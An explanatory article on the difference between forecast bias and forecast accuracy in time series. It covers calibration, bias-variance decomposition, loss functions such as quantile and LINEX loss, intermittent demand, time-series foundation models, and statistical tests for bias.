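# Forecast bias and forecast accuracy in time series: when a biased forecast is the better one

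## What unbiased and accurate mean for a forecast

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity at successive times, such as a shop's monthly sales or the hourly return on a share. A point forecast is a single number that predicts a future value. It is unbiased if it is neither too high nor too low on average, and accurate if its errors are small. The two properties often go together, but removing a bias can make the errors larger, and some users are better off with a biased forecast.

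The forecast error is the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error is an over-forecast. Many statisticians subtract the other way round, so anyone comparing two accounts of the same bias should check the sign. The bias is the expected forecast error. It can't be observed directly, so people estimate it with the mean error, the average of past errors, in which an over-forecast of 5 cancels an under-forecast of 5. Errors don't cancel in measures of accuracy. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared errors, so one miss of 4 counts as much as sixteen misses of 1. Most of the classical theory uses MSE, and accuracy here means a low MSE unless another measure is named.

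*Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives an example in which monthly sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecaster predicts 11 every month. The errors alternate between +1 and −1, so the mean error is 0 and the MSE is 1. A second forecaster predicts the alternation but is always 0.5 too low, forecasting 9.5 when sales are 10 and 11.5 when they are 12. The mean error is then −0.5 and the MSE is 0.25. Someone who orders stock month by month would prefer the biased forecast. Someone who needs only the ten-month total would prefer the constant 11, because it adds up to the actual total of 110, while the biased forecasts add up to 105.

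Still, the second forecaster's bias is pure waste. Add 0.5 to each forecast and every error disappears. For any set of errors,

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors around their mean,

which comes to 0 + 1 for the constant forecast and 0.25 + 0 for the low one. Shifting all the forecasts by the same amount changes only the squared mean error. So a constant bias of known size costs nothing to remove, and nobody should defend one on grounds of squared error. The bias worth arguing about comes attached to a forecasting rule that varies less from sample to sample, and taking the bias out puts the variation back in.

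### Three senses of unbiased

In the weakest sense, a forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero over all occasions. If F is the forecast and Y is the actual value, F is unconditionally unbiased when E[F − Y] = 0. The constant forecast of 11 meets this condition, since (1 − 1)/2 = 0. So does a third forecaster who exaggerates the alternation by predicting 9 before every 10 and 13 before every 12, since (−1 + 1)/2 = 0.

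A forecast is conditionally unbiased if its expected error is zero given some stated information. If that information is the forecast itself, outcomes after a forecast of x must average x. The exaggerating forecaster fails this test because sales are 12 after every forecast of 13, an error of 13 − 12 = +1. The constant forecast passes because outcomes after a forecast of 11 average (10 + 12)/2 = 11. But the constant forecast fails if the information is last month's sales, because sales of 12 are followed by sales of 10, an error of 11 − 10 = +1. A claim that a forecast is conditionally unbiased therefore has to specify the information it is conditional on.

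Statisticians call this property calibration. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) defines it for any information set and calls it "auto-calibration" when the only information is the forecast itself. Users can take an auto-calibrated forecast "as is", according to *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022), which traces the idea to Henri Theil in 1961 and to Mincer and Zarnowitz's *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1969). The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression fits a straight line to actual values against forecasts, and auto-calibration implies an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the sales example, the forecaster who is always 0.5 low gets an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 1. The exaggerating forecaster gets an intercept of 5.5 and a slope of 0.5. The fitted line also corrects this forecaster's forecasts, changing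 13 to 5.5 + 0.5 × 13 = 12.

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) points out that a forecast that is unbiased given everything the forecaster knew is also unbiased given its own value. If F = E[Y | information], then averaging over all occasions with the same forecast gives E[Y | F] = F. Averaging again over all forecasts gives E[F − Y] = 0. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the constant and exaggerated forecasts show.

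An auto-calibrated forecast, one for which E[Y | F] = F, is not necessarily accurate. Its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so MSE = Var(Y) − Var(F). The constant forecast 11 has zero variance, so its MSE is Var(Y), the highest an auto-calibrated forecast can have. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) concludes that more variability is desirable among auto-calibrated forecasts because it reflects more information. Without auto-calibration, the extra variability may just be noise.

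A forecast can fail a calibration test and still be more accurate than one that passes, as Dimitriadis and Puke found when they compared one-day-ahead forecasts of the variance of returns on the S&P E-mini future, a heavily traded stock-index contract, from 2008 to 2022. One model, HAR, uses prices from within the day; the other was a basic GARCH model, a standard way of forecasting variance from past returns. They scored both with a loss function that, like squared error, is minimised by forecasting the true conditional variance. HAR scored 1.775 and GARCH 2.522, where lower is better. Yet the Mincer–Zarnowitz test of calibration rejected HAR (p = 0.001) and did not reject GARCH (p = 0.991). Recalibrating the HAR forecasts in hindsight would improve their score by only 0.034, while GARCH trails by 0.747 because it distinguishes calm days from turbulent ones less well.

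In the remaining sense, a forecasting rule is unbiased for fixed parameters if its expected error over repeated samples is zero whatever the true parameter values are. The parameters are the fixed numbers that govern the process, and the forecaster does not know them. Suppose a shop launches many new products. Half of them sell 8 a week on average and half sell 12, and each week a product's sales are either 2 above or 2 below its average, with equal chance. The forecaster sees one week of a product's sales and must forecast the next.

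The obvious rule is to repeat the first week's figure. For a product that averages 12, the forecast is equally likely to be 10 or 14, so the average error is (10 + 14)/2 − 12 = 0. For a product that averages 8, it is (6 + 10)/2 − 8 = 0. The rule is therefore unbiased for fixed parameters, but it is biased given the forecast. Only a product that averages 12 can sell 14 in its first week, so after a forecast of 14, sales average 12 and the expected error is +2.

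A new rule uses shrinkage to pull each forecast halfway towards 10, the average over all products. It forecasts 8 after a first week of 6, 10 after a 10 and 12 after a 14, and later sales average the forecast amount in each case. The rule is therefore unbiased given the forecast, but it is biased for fixed parameters. For a product that averages 12, the bias is (10 + 12)/2 − 12 = −1, and for one that averages 8 it is +1. The new rule is also more accurate, with an MSE of 6 against 8. The forecaster cannot correct the bias without knowing which half of the products need a correction of +1 and which half need −1, and nobody knows that.

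The conflict between the two senses is general. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, note that an estimate can be both the conditional mean of a parameter given the data and unbiased for every value of the parameter only if its expected squared error is zero. Let m be the parameter and d the estimate. If d is the conditional mean given the data, then E[dm] = E[d²]. If d is unbiased for every m, then E[dm] = E[m²]. If both hold, E[(d − m)²] = E[d²] − 2E[dm] + E[m²] = 0. So unless the data reveal the parameter exactly, a forecaster has to choose between the two properties. This choice assumes that the parameter has a distribution, as it does across a shop's products. A forecaster with a single product and no idea how well similar products sell has no obvious value to shrink towards.

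Unbiasedness for fixed parameters can also be easy to achieve. An autoregression forecasts a series from its own recent values, or lags. If its random shocks have a symmetric distribution, an autoregression fitted by least squares gives unbiased forecasts even when it has the wrong number of lags. A model that omits an important lag can therefore be unbiased but needlessly inaccurate. Dufour (1985), in *Unbiasedness of Predictions from Estimated Vector Autoregressions*, extends the unbiasedness result to several series at once.

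### The best forecast when the distribution is known

Take a forecaster who knows the whole distribution of the next value given the information available. Let μ be its mean, the conditional mean, and write Y = μ + ε, where the noise ε averages zero given that information. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, set out the standard argument step by step. For any forecast F the error is

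F − Y = (F − μ) − ε.

Squaring and averaging gives

MSE = E[(F − μ)²] − 2E[(F − μ)ε] + E[ε²].

The middle term is zero. Once the information is fixed, F − μ is just a number, and ε averages zero whatever that number is. (The step fails if information from the future has leaked into the forecast. The middle term can then take either sign, and the measured MSE can look better than any honest forecast could achieve.) What remains is

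MSE = E[(F − μ)²] + σ²,

where σ² is the average squared noise. No forecast can do anything about σ², and the other term is smallest, at zero, when F = μ. So the conditional mean minimises MSE.

It is also unbiased, because its error is −ε, which averages zero given the information and therefore overall. Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, stress that this requires only that the series have finite means and second moments. The result depends on squared error, and under other loss functions (rules that define how bad each possible error is) the best forecast can be biased.

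In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus noise with mean zero, so the conditional mean, μ, is the last observed value and needs no calculation. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that a more complex method can beat this forecast on such a series only by chance.

The best forecast leaves out the noise, so it varies less than the outcomes do, and where little is predictable it hardly varies at all. A flat forecast is therefore not, by itself, evidence of bias. If the predictable variance is a hundredth of the noise variance, even the ideal forecast has only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the outcomes. Wan and colleagues ran time series foundation models, which are large neural networks pretrained on many series, on hourly returns of 1,000 US shares and got nearly flat forecasts. Part of that flatness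 was a fault, since the forecasts also ranked the shares poorly, but even an ideal forecast would be nearly flat if the returns were that hard to predict.

### What estimation adds

In practice the forecaster does not know μ and has to fit a model to a limited sample. A different sample from the same process would have given different parameters and a different forecast. Hold the current situation fixed, meaning the recent values that go into the forecast, and let F̄ be the average forecast over all the samples that might have arisen. Then

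F − Y = (F − F̄) + (F̄ − μ) − ε.

Assume that the sample used for estimation is independent of both the current situation and the noise to come. Square and average again. The product of F − F̄ with F̄ − μ averages zero, because F̄ − μ is a fixed number here and F − F̄ averages zero by construction. Both products with ε average zero because the noise is independent of the sample and has mean zero. That leaves

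MSE = σ² + variance of the forecast + (bias)²,

with bias = F̄ − μ. For a new product that averages 12, repeating the first week's sales gives 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, and shrinking halfway gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. The shrunken forecast takes on one unit of squared bias and sheds three of variance.

The MSE over many situations averages the squared bias in each, so biases of opposite sign add up in the MSE even though they cancel in the mean error. For example, given last month's sales, the constant forecast of 11 has a bias of +1 before every 10 and −1 before every 12. Its mean error is zero, but its MSE is 1, all of it from squared bias.

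Papers split the total error slightly differently. *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) defines the bias term as the average squared gap between the ideal forecast and the best forecast that the chosen type of model could give with unlimited data. Its variance term covers all the error that comes from fitting the model to a finite sample, including any systematic error in the fitted parameters. Two papers can therefore report different biases for the same forecasts without either being wrong.

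The variance term can be large even when bias is negligible. In the simulations in *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026), three methods of forecasting several steps ahead all had a bias near zero on a linear process, but the one that fits a separate model for each step had a high variance. At the highest noise level, the paper's own method had roughly 40 to 55% less variance than this separate-model method, both on the linear process and on two nonlinear ones.

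The independence assumption usually fails in time series forecasting. It would hold if one fitted the model to one series and then forecast a separate series from the same process. But forecasters nearly always continue the series they fitted, so the recent values used to make the forecast are also the last values in the estimation sample. If those values are unusual, they affect both the parameter estimates and the starting point of the forecast. Future noise is still independent of the past if the shocks are independent. But if one holds the recent values fixed, one must average over only the samples that end in those values, and these differ from typical samples of the process.

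Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, studied stationary autoregressions, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. With k lags and about N observations, the MSE exceeds the noise variance σ² by roughly the sum of a variance term, (k/N)σ², and a squared bias term from the lags left out. With five lags and 100 observations, the variance term is about 5% of the noise variance. In long samples the formula holds whether one forecasts the same series or an independent copy, but Ing and Wei found this somewhat surprising and warn against taking it for granted. For a random walk with an estimated coefficient, the excess when forecasting the same series is only about 15% of the excess for an independent copy (a ratio of 2 to 13.29). The decomposition is therefore a good guide for long stationary series, but for series that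 wander, at least the size of the excess it gives can be badly off.

A forecaster who knows the distribution, and whose user cares only about squared error, has no reason to accept any bias, because the conditional mean is both unbiased and the most accurate forecast. A biased forecast can therefore be better only in three cases. First, the forecaster may have to estimate parameters, as with the new products, and accepting some bias can then reduce the variance. Second, the user's loss may not be squared error. When misses in one direction hurt more, the best forecast is generally biased in the other direction, as Francis Diebold explains in a blog post, *prelude to mind blowing result* (2014). Third, the forecast may have some purpose besides being close to the outcome, such as giving a sales team a target.

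## Choosing which point of the distribution to report

A forecaster who knows the whole distribution of next month's sales still has to choose one number to report. Under squared error, the best choice is the conditional mean, which is unbiased. Under most other loss functions, the best choice usually differs from the mean, so a good forecaster will bias the forecast on purpose. This bias would remain even with unlimited data, because it does not come from estimation error.

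### Absolute error and lopsided costs

Under absolute error, a miss of 4 counts four times as much as a miss of 1. Raising the forecast by a small amount increases the error by that amount when the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by the same amount when the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as the outcome is more likely to be above the forecast than below it. The expected error is smallest at the median, which has half the probability on each side.

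The same reasoning works when the two directions have different costs. Let each unit of over-forecast cost o and each unit of under-forecast cost u. Raising the forecast F by a small unit adds o if the outcome Y turns out lower and saves u if it turns out higher. The expected cost and the expected saving balance when

P(Y ≤ F) = u / (u + o).

The best forecast is therefore a quantile, a value that the outcome stays below with a given probability. If an unmet order costs a shop 3 and an unsold item costs 1, the shop should use the 75% quantile, since 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Economists call this loss function lin-lin because it is linear on each side of zero. Machine learning researchers call it quantile loss or pinball loss and set u = q and o = 1 − q, which makes the q quantile the best forecast. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) averages this loss over nine values of q to train a new foundation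 model, so the model learns to predict nine quantiles at once.

### A lognormal example

Sales can't fall below zero but occasionally run very high. Forecasters often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed. If the median is 100 and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the high outcomes pull the mean up to 100 × exp(0.5²/2) = 113.3. The 75% quantile is 100 × exp(0.5 × 0.674) = 140.

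Businesses often judge forecasts by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average of |F − Y|/Y. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) cites a 2007 survey in which 44% of respondents used percentage errors and only 9% used squared errors. Dividing by Y weights each absolute error by 1/Y, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution reweighted by 1/Y, which gives low outcomes more weight. For a lognormal with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the reweighting lowers the mean of the logarithm by 0.5² = 0.25 and leaves its spread unchanged, so the best forecast is 100 × exp(−0.25) = 77.9.

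Each of the three forecasts comes out best on its own measure:

| Forecast | Bias | Root MSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113.3 (mean) | 0 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 (median) | −13.3 | 61.8 | 43.4 | 43.4% |
| 77.9 (best for MAPE) | −35.4 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 38.3% |

For this series, a company that pays bonuses for a low MAPE rewards forecasts 31% below the mean, because an under-forecast of sales can never be more than 100% wrong, while an over-forecast can be wrong by any percentage. If the company divided each error by the forecast instead of the actual value, it would reward over-forecasting, and the best forecast would be 128. The mean, the median and the forecast that minimises MAPE move further apart as the skew increases. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) uses a more skewed lognormal series, for which they are about 4.5, 2.5 and 1.

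Monthly medians, unlike monthly means, generally can't be added to get the corresponding figure for the year, and the median's low MAE doesn't reflect this drawback. If every month follows the distribution above, a planner who adds twelve monthly medians will budget for sales of 1,200, but the expected total is 1,360.

When a distribution is skewed enough, a nearly useless forecast can beat an expert one on absolute error. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value that averages about 1. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true conditional mean each day, which gave a mean absolute error of 0.97 and an MSE of 5.07. Another reported 0.05 every day and had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96, but a much higher MSE, 7.61. A third, who also knew the process but reported the conditional median, had an absolute error of only 0.86. Absolute error can therefore be used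 to identify skilled forecasters. The first forecaster lost to the constant on this measure only because they reported the mean, whereas the median minimizes expected absolute error.

### When demand is usually zero

Spare parts and slow-moving goods have no sales in most periods. If the chance of a sale in a period is below one half, median sales are zero, so forecasting zero minimises the expected absolute error.

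Suppose a part sells 30 units with probability 0.4 and otherwise none, so mean demand is 12. A forecast of 12 has a mean absolute error of 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 18 = 14.4, while a forecast of zero has a mean absolute error of 0.4 × 30 = 12. But the forecast of 12 has the lower mean squared error (MSE), at 216 compared with 360. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* gives a similar example with simulated demand that varies around 30 when it occurs. On the last 50 periods, the historical average had a higher mean absolute error than a forecast of zero (15.4 compared with 12.4) but a lower MSE (265 compared with 418).

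Gilliland reports in *The objectives of forecasting* that Ruud Teunter compared forecasting methods in 2008 on 5,000 real products with intermittent demand. A forecast of zero in every period had the lowest error, beating a moving average, exponential smoothing, bootstrapping and three versions of Croston's method, a standard technique for such products. Gilliland does not name the error measure, but on squared error a reasonable estimate of the mean would normally beat zero.

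A zero forecast also loses information. A part with a 1% chance of selling and a part with a 49% chance both have a median of zero. Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *When, Not How Much*, tested 12 foundation models, seven of which report medians, on sparse series. On four of the five datasets, the forecasts from these seven stayed close to zero for the whole 64-period horizon in 11 to 54% of the test windows, although every window contained some activity. The other five models' forecasts did so in at most 2%. But both groups were about equally poor at ranking the periods by their chance of activity, so the zeros can't fully explain the poor ranking.

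A forecaster who picks the method with the lowest absolute error may therefore end up with too little stock. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) ranked 38 methods on data for several thousand parts from a contractor that supplies spares for fleets of equipment. Deliveries take months, and an order counts as filled only if every part is available. Methods with lower absolute error tended to result in fewer filled orders (rank correlation −0.56). Stock based on forecasts from TimesFM, a Google foundation model, filled 54% of orders. Croston's method raised this to 86% but required nearly four times as much stock. In a sample of 500 parts, TimesFM under-forecast a year's demand by 8.3 units on average, and Croston's method over-forecast it by 8.9. Multiplying the TimesFM forecasts by 0.75 gave the lowest absolute error of the factors tested, but removing their bias required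 a factor of about 1.39.

This result does not show that over-forecasting is a good policy in general. All 38 methods used the same rule for safety stock. When Chin and colleagues gave each method its own cost-minimising safety factor, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. On retail sales with few zeros, the more accurate methods gave better service.

### From a constant bias to a changing one

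When outcomes are normally distributed, the mean and the median are equal, so the forecast that minimises expected absolute error is unbiased. The best forecast is still biased when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. If the outcome is Y = μ + ε, where μ is the conditional mean and ε is normal noise with a fixed variance, then a forecast of μ + k has error k − ε. Because ε has the same distribution on every occasion, the same k minimises the expected loss each time. The best forecast is therefore the conditional mean plus a constant for any loss function that depends only on the error.

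The economist Clive Granger established this in 1969 in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (reprinted as Granger, 2001). There he also recommends a constant adjustment as a useful approximation where it is not exactly optimal.

Granger also asked when the constant is zero. Symmetric costs and a symmetric distribution are enough if the distribution also has a single peak. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, gives an alternative to the single peak, that the cost must rise strictly with the size of the error, but this condition fails as stated. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and the cost is the square root of the error's size. Forecasting the mean, 0, always costs 1. Forecasting +1 costs either 0 or 1.41, an average of 0.71. The condition works if each extra unit of error also costs at least as much as the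 one before.

The fixed variance is a more serious restriction, because many economic and financial series alternate between calm and turbulent periods. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) lets the variance change over time. The best forecast is still the conditional mean plus an adjustment, but the adjustment now depends on the current variance. Under lin-lin loss with normal noise, the adjustment is z × σ, where σ is the current standard deviation and z is the standard normal quantile for u/(u + o).

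Suppose under-forecasts cost 3 per unit and over-forecasts 1, so that z = 0.674. Half the time the series is calm, with σ = 1, and half the time it is turbulent, with σ = 3. The best forecast is 0.67 above the mean in calm periods and 2.02 above it in turbulent ones. A forecaster who ignores the changes would use the average variance, (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and always add 0.674 × √5 = 1.51. The expected losses are:

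| Forecast | Calm | Turbulent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 0.674σ | 1.27 | 3.81 | 2.54 |
| Mean + 1.51 | 1.62 | 3.87 | 2.75 |
| Mean | 1.60 | 4.79 | 3.19 |

In calm periods the constant adjustment is slightly worse than no adjustment. Christoffersen and Diebold show that this always happens once volatility is low enough. A forecaster with asymmetric losses therefore needs a model of the variance even to produce a point forecast. If the noise isn't normal, the adjustment can also depend on other features of its distribution, such as skewness.

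### Zellner's LINEX example

Lin-lin costs change abruptly at zero. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, uses a smooth alternative called LINEX, which Hal Varian had introduced in work on real-estate assessment. For a forecast error e = F − Y, the loss is

L(e) = b[exp(ae) − ae − 1], with b > 0 and a ≠ 0.

If a is positive, the loss grows almost exponentially for over-forecasts and almost linearly for under-forecasts. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the loss is 4.39 for an over-forecast of 4 and 1.14 for an under-forecast of 4. For a small error e, the loss is close to a²e²/2 (when b = 1), so it behaves like squared error.

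To find the best forecast, take the expected loss over the possible outcomes:

E[L] = b{exp(aF) E[exp(−aY)] − a(F − E[Y]) − 1}.

Differentiating with respect to F and setting the result to zero gives exp(aF) E[exp(−aY)] = 1, and so

F = −(1/a) log E[exp(−aY)].

If Y is normal with mean m and variance v, then E[exp(−aY)] = exp(−am + a²v/2), and the formula reduces to

F = m − av/2.

Zellner applies this to a linear regression with normal errors. In this case, m is the ordinary least squares forecast, and v is the noise variance plus the variance from estimating the coefficients. So a forecaster with less data should make a larger adjustment. With a = 0.5 and v = 4, the adjustment is 0.5 × 4/2 = 1, and a least squares forecast of 50 becomes 49.

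The least squares forecast is unbiased, so the adjusted forecast has a bias of −av/2 = −1. Its MSE is 5 instead of 4. But its expected LINEX loss is lower. The least squares error is normal with mean 0 and variance v, which gives an expected loss of

b[exp(a²v/2) − 1] = b[exp(0.5) − 1] = 0.65b.

For the adjusted forecast, the expected value of exp(ae) is exactly 1, and −a times the bias is a²v/2. The expected loss is therefore

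b[1 + a²v/2 − 1] = 0.5b,

which is 23% lower. Since exp(x) − 1 is greater than x for every positive x, the adjusted forecast wins whatever the true regression coefficients are. Statisticians call the least squares forecast inadmissible under this loss. Zellner adds that the result survives when the forecaster has to estimate v from the residuals.

The bias also contains information about the loss function. If someone makes many forecasts in this way, their mean error should be about −a times the average v, divided by 2. Zellner turns this around to estimate the asymmetry:

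estimated a = −2 × (mean error) / (average estimated v).

A mean error of −1 with an average v of 4 gives a = 0.5. The estimator is unbiased if the forecaster minimises LINEX loss in this model, but it is noisy. With 25 independent errors of variance 4, the mean error has a standard error of 0.4, so the estimate of a has a standard error of about 0.2. A non-zero mean error may also come from an unusual period or a mistake, so inferring a forecaster's loss from survey data is risky.

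The adjustment is proportional to the variance under LINEX loss and to the standard deviation under lin-lin loss. If the standard deviation triples from 1 to 3, a LINEX forecaster with a = 0.5 increases the adjustment ninefold, from 0.25 to 2.25. The forecaster therefore needs to know how fast the loss grows with the error, as well as which direction of error is worse. The LINEX formula m − av/2 also depends on normality. If the outcome is lognormal and a is negative, every forecast has an infinite expected loss, because the tail of the distribution decays too slowly to offset the exponential growth of the loss. Lin-lin loss avoids this problem because the optimal forecast is a quantile of whatever distribution the forecaster has.

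### Matching the model, the measure and the use

Before reporting a number, a forecaster should check that the training loss and the evaluation measure both match the quantity the user wants. Rostami-Tabar advises starting from how the forecast will be used and working backwards. A budget that adds up many items needs means, so squared error suits both training and evaluation. A stock level needs a quantile and quantile loss, unless the stock rule already adds a safety margin.

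Often nobody has told the forecaster what the number is for. Gneiting proposes that the user either announce the loss function in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and then score the forecast with a measure that this quantity minimises. Some quantities have no such measure of their own, including expected shortfall, which banks use to describe the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases.

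Users of foundation models need to check this, because the models differ. Of the 15 models in Wan and colleagues' survey with a disclosed forecasting loss, four use squared error or something close to it, and six use quantile loss. Developers also change the loss between versions. The survey lists the 2024 TimesFM under squared error, but *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a successor that predicts nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Schoess and von Wangenheim used the successor's median as the point forecast.

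*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) makes the three choices consistently in its main benchmarks. It trains the model on quantile loss and scores the point forecasts by scaled absolute error, for which the median is the right forecast. *MACROCAST* (2026), a foundation model for macroeconomic series, learns nine quantiles and reports the median, but its evaluation uses root mean squared error, for which the mean would be right. How much this mismatch matters depends on the skew of the predicted distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, the mismatch has no effect. In the lognormal example, reporting the median instead of the mean raises the root mean squared error by only 2.4% but introduces a bias of −13.3.

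*Forecasting and loss functions* argues that matching is impractical because one forecast has many uses, and that there is little evidence it would change which methods win forecasting competitions. Some results support this. When Modern Forecasting compared three automatic methods on 111 monthly demographic series, they ranked the same on absolute and squared error, with nearly identical margins. But for intermittent demand, zero can be the best forecast or one of the worst, depending on the measure. The evaluation measure therefore has to fit the forecast's use, even if the training loss does not.

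When a forecast has several users, the forecaster can publish the whole distribution, as Granger suggested in 1999, and let each user take the appropriate number. Publishing a few quantiles is only a partial substitute. In the lognormal example, the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% average 107.7, which is closer to the mean of 113.3 than the median is, but still too low because they miss most of the upper tail.

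## Measuring bias and testing for it

Anyone with a record of forecasts and outcomes can check whether the errors average about zero, as they should if the forecaster reports the conditional mean. If the forecaster reports a 75% quantile, the test is instead whether about 75% of outcomes fall below the forecast.

### Lining up forecasts and outcomes

The evaluator pairs each forecast with its outcome and keeps a separate list for each horizon, the time between forecast and outcome. Forecasts of the same outcome made at different times tend to miss in the same direction, so putting them in one list exaggerates the amount of evidence.

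Sorting by horizon can leave very little data. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compares the Bank of England's inflation forecasts with a Treasury survey of about 30 professional forecasters, who predict inflation for the fourth quarter of the year. The horizon shrinks as the year goes on, so Coroneo uses the August forecast for one quarter ahead, the May forecast for two and the previous November's for four. That gives one forecast a year at each horizon, or 20 between 2004 and 2023.

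The outcome may also exist in several versions, because statistical agencies revise their data. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, regressed the revised figures for US inflation in the 1970s on the first published ones and got an intercept of 2.95 and a slope of 0.67. A forecaster who had predicted every first release exactly would have got the same intercept and slope, and failed a test of bias against the revised data. The evaluator should decide which version the forecaster was trying to predict before computing any errors.

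### The mean error and its standard error

A test for bias compares the mean error with how far from zero it could be by chance. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the mean of n errors has a standard error of s/√n. In a large sample, a mean error more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant at the 5% level.

Errors are rarely independent when the horizon is longer than the gap between forecasts. Suppose a series is a random walk and someone forecasts it four quarters ahead every quarter. Each error comes from four quarterly shocks, and the next error shares three of them, so successive errors have a correlation of 0.75. The correlations two and three quarters apart are 0.5 and 0.25. In a long record, the variance of the mean error is therefore

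(s²/n) × [1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)] = 4s²/n,

and the standard error is twice s/√n. For forecasts h steps ahead of a random walk, the same sum multiplies the standard error by √h.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate the correlations. The usual method is the Newey–West estimator, which gives

variance of the mean error = (1/n)[c₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/(L+1)) cⱼ],

where cⱼ is the sample covariance of errors j periods apart and the sum runs from j = 1 to L. The weights guarantee that the variance can't come out negative, but they also shrink it. In the four-quarter example, L = 3 covers every non-zero correlation, yet the formula gives 11/16 of the true variance even when the covariances are exactly right. A larger L reduces this shortfall and makes the estimate noisier.

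As a result, the tests reject too often. Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, simulated series with a true mean of zero and the kind of overlap that multi-step forecasts produce. They studied differences in accuracy between two forecasts, but testing whether those differences average zero works the same way as testing a mean error. With 50 observations and the default software settings, a Newey–West test at the 5% level wrongly rejected about 13% of the time for two-step forecasts and 10% for three-step forecasts. With 400 observations, the rates were still about 10% and 9%. A self-normalised test wrongly rejected about 6% of the time with 50 observations. It divides the mean by a measure of how much the running total of the deviations fluctuates, so it requires no variance estimate or choice of L.

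Another remedy is to keep the Newey–West estimate but use a larger critical value. For samples of 20 with L chosen by a standard rule, Coroneo uses 2.57 instead of 1.96.

From 2014 to 2018, the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead were 0.54 percentage points too high on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.91. If the 20 errors were independent, the standard error of their mean would be 0.91/√20 = 0.20, putting the mean error 2.7 standard errors from zero. But successive errors had a correlation of 0.90, higher than in the random walk example. Just doubling the standard error, as in that example, puts the mean error only 1.3 standard errors from zero, well short of statistical significance.

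From 2019 to 2023 the mean error at the same horizon was −1.36, mainly because inflation surged in 2022. The median error was +0.20, so the forecasts were too high in at least half of the quarters and far too low in a few. The Bank's published forecast is also the most likely value, which differs from the mean of its forecast distribution when the risks are lopsided.

The opposite can happen when a record contains no rare event but the forecaster rightly allowed for one. Suppose demand has a 5% chance each year of falling by 40 units. The correct mean forecast is then 2 units below the usual level. There is a 36% chance of no fall in 20 years, in which case the forecasts will look 2 units too low. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, which traded for years in forward markets below its fixed exchange rate because traders thought a devaluation might come.

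### How little a short record reveals

Even with independent errors, moderate biases are hard to detect. Suppose the true bias is 0.2 standard deviations of the error. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the evaluator needs the bias to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. The standard error is 1/√n standard deviations, so

n = (2.80/0.2)² = 196.

Collecting the required 196 quarterly forecasts would take 49 years. With 20 forecasts, the chance of detecting this bias is only about 15%, and a bias would have to be about 0.63 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the errors overlap as in the four-quarter random walk example, the required number of forecasts rises fourfold to 784.

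A mean error that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that a forecast is unbiased. It's better to report the mean error with a confidence interval, which shows how large a bias is consistent with the data. A bias of 0.2 standard deviations of the forecast error accounts for only 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the MSE, so missing it matters little to someone who cares only about squared error.

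### The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression

The mean error test can miss a forecaster who exaggerates, because the errors may cancel out. The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression looks for this fault by fitting

Y = a + bF + v

by least squares, where v is the residual, and comparing a with 0 and b with 1.

The usual test checks both values together. Least squares makes the line pass through the point of average forecast and average outcome, so when forecasts are mostly positive, a sample that gives too steep a slope also tends to give too low an intercept. Looking at the two separately ignores this connection. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Quantitative methods in finance*, sets out the joint test. Let d be the pair (a, b − 1) as estimated, and V the estimated covariance matrix of the two coefficients. The test statistic is

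W = d′V⁻¹d,

which in large samples follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom if the forecast is unbiased. A value above 5.99 is significant at the 5% level. V has to allow for autocorrelation, just like the standard error of the mean error, and Vansteenberghe uses Newey–West with 12 lags for monthly data. When the joint test rejects, Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend separate tests of the mean error and the slope to find out what went wrong.

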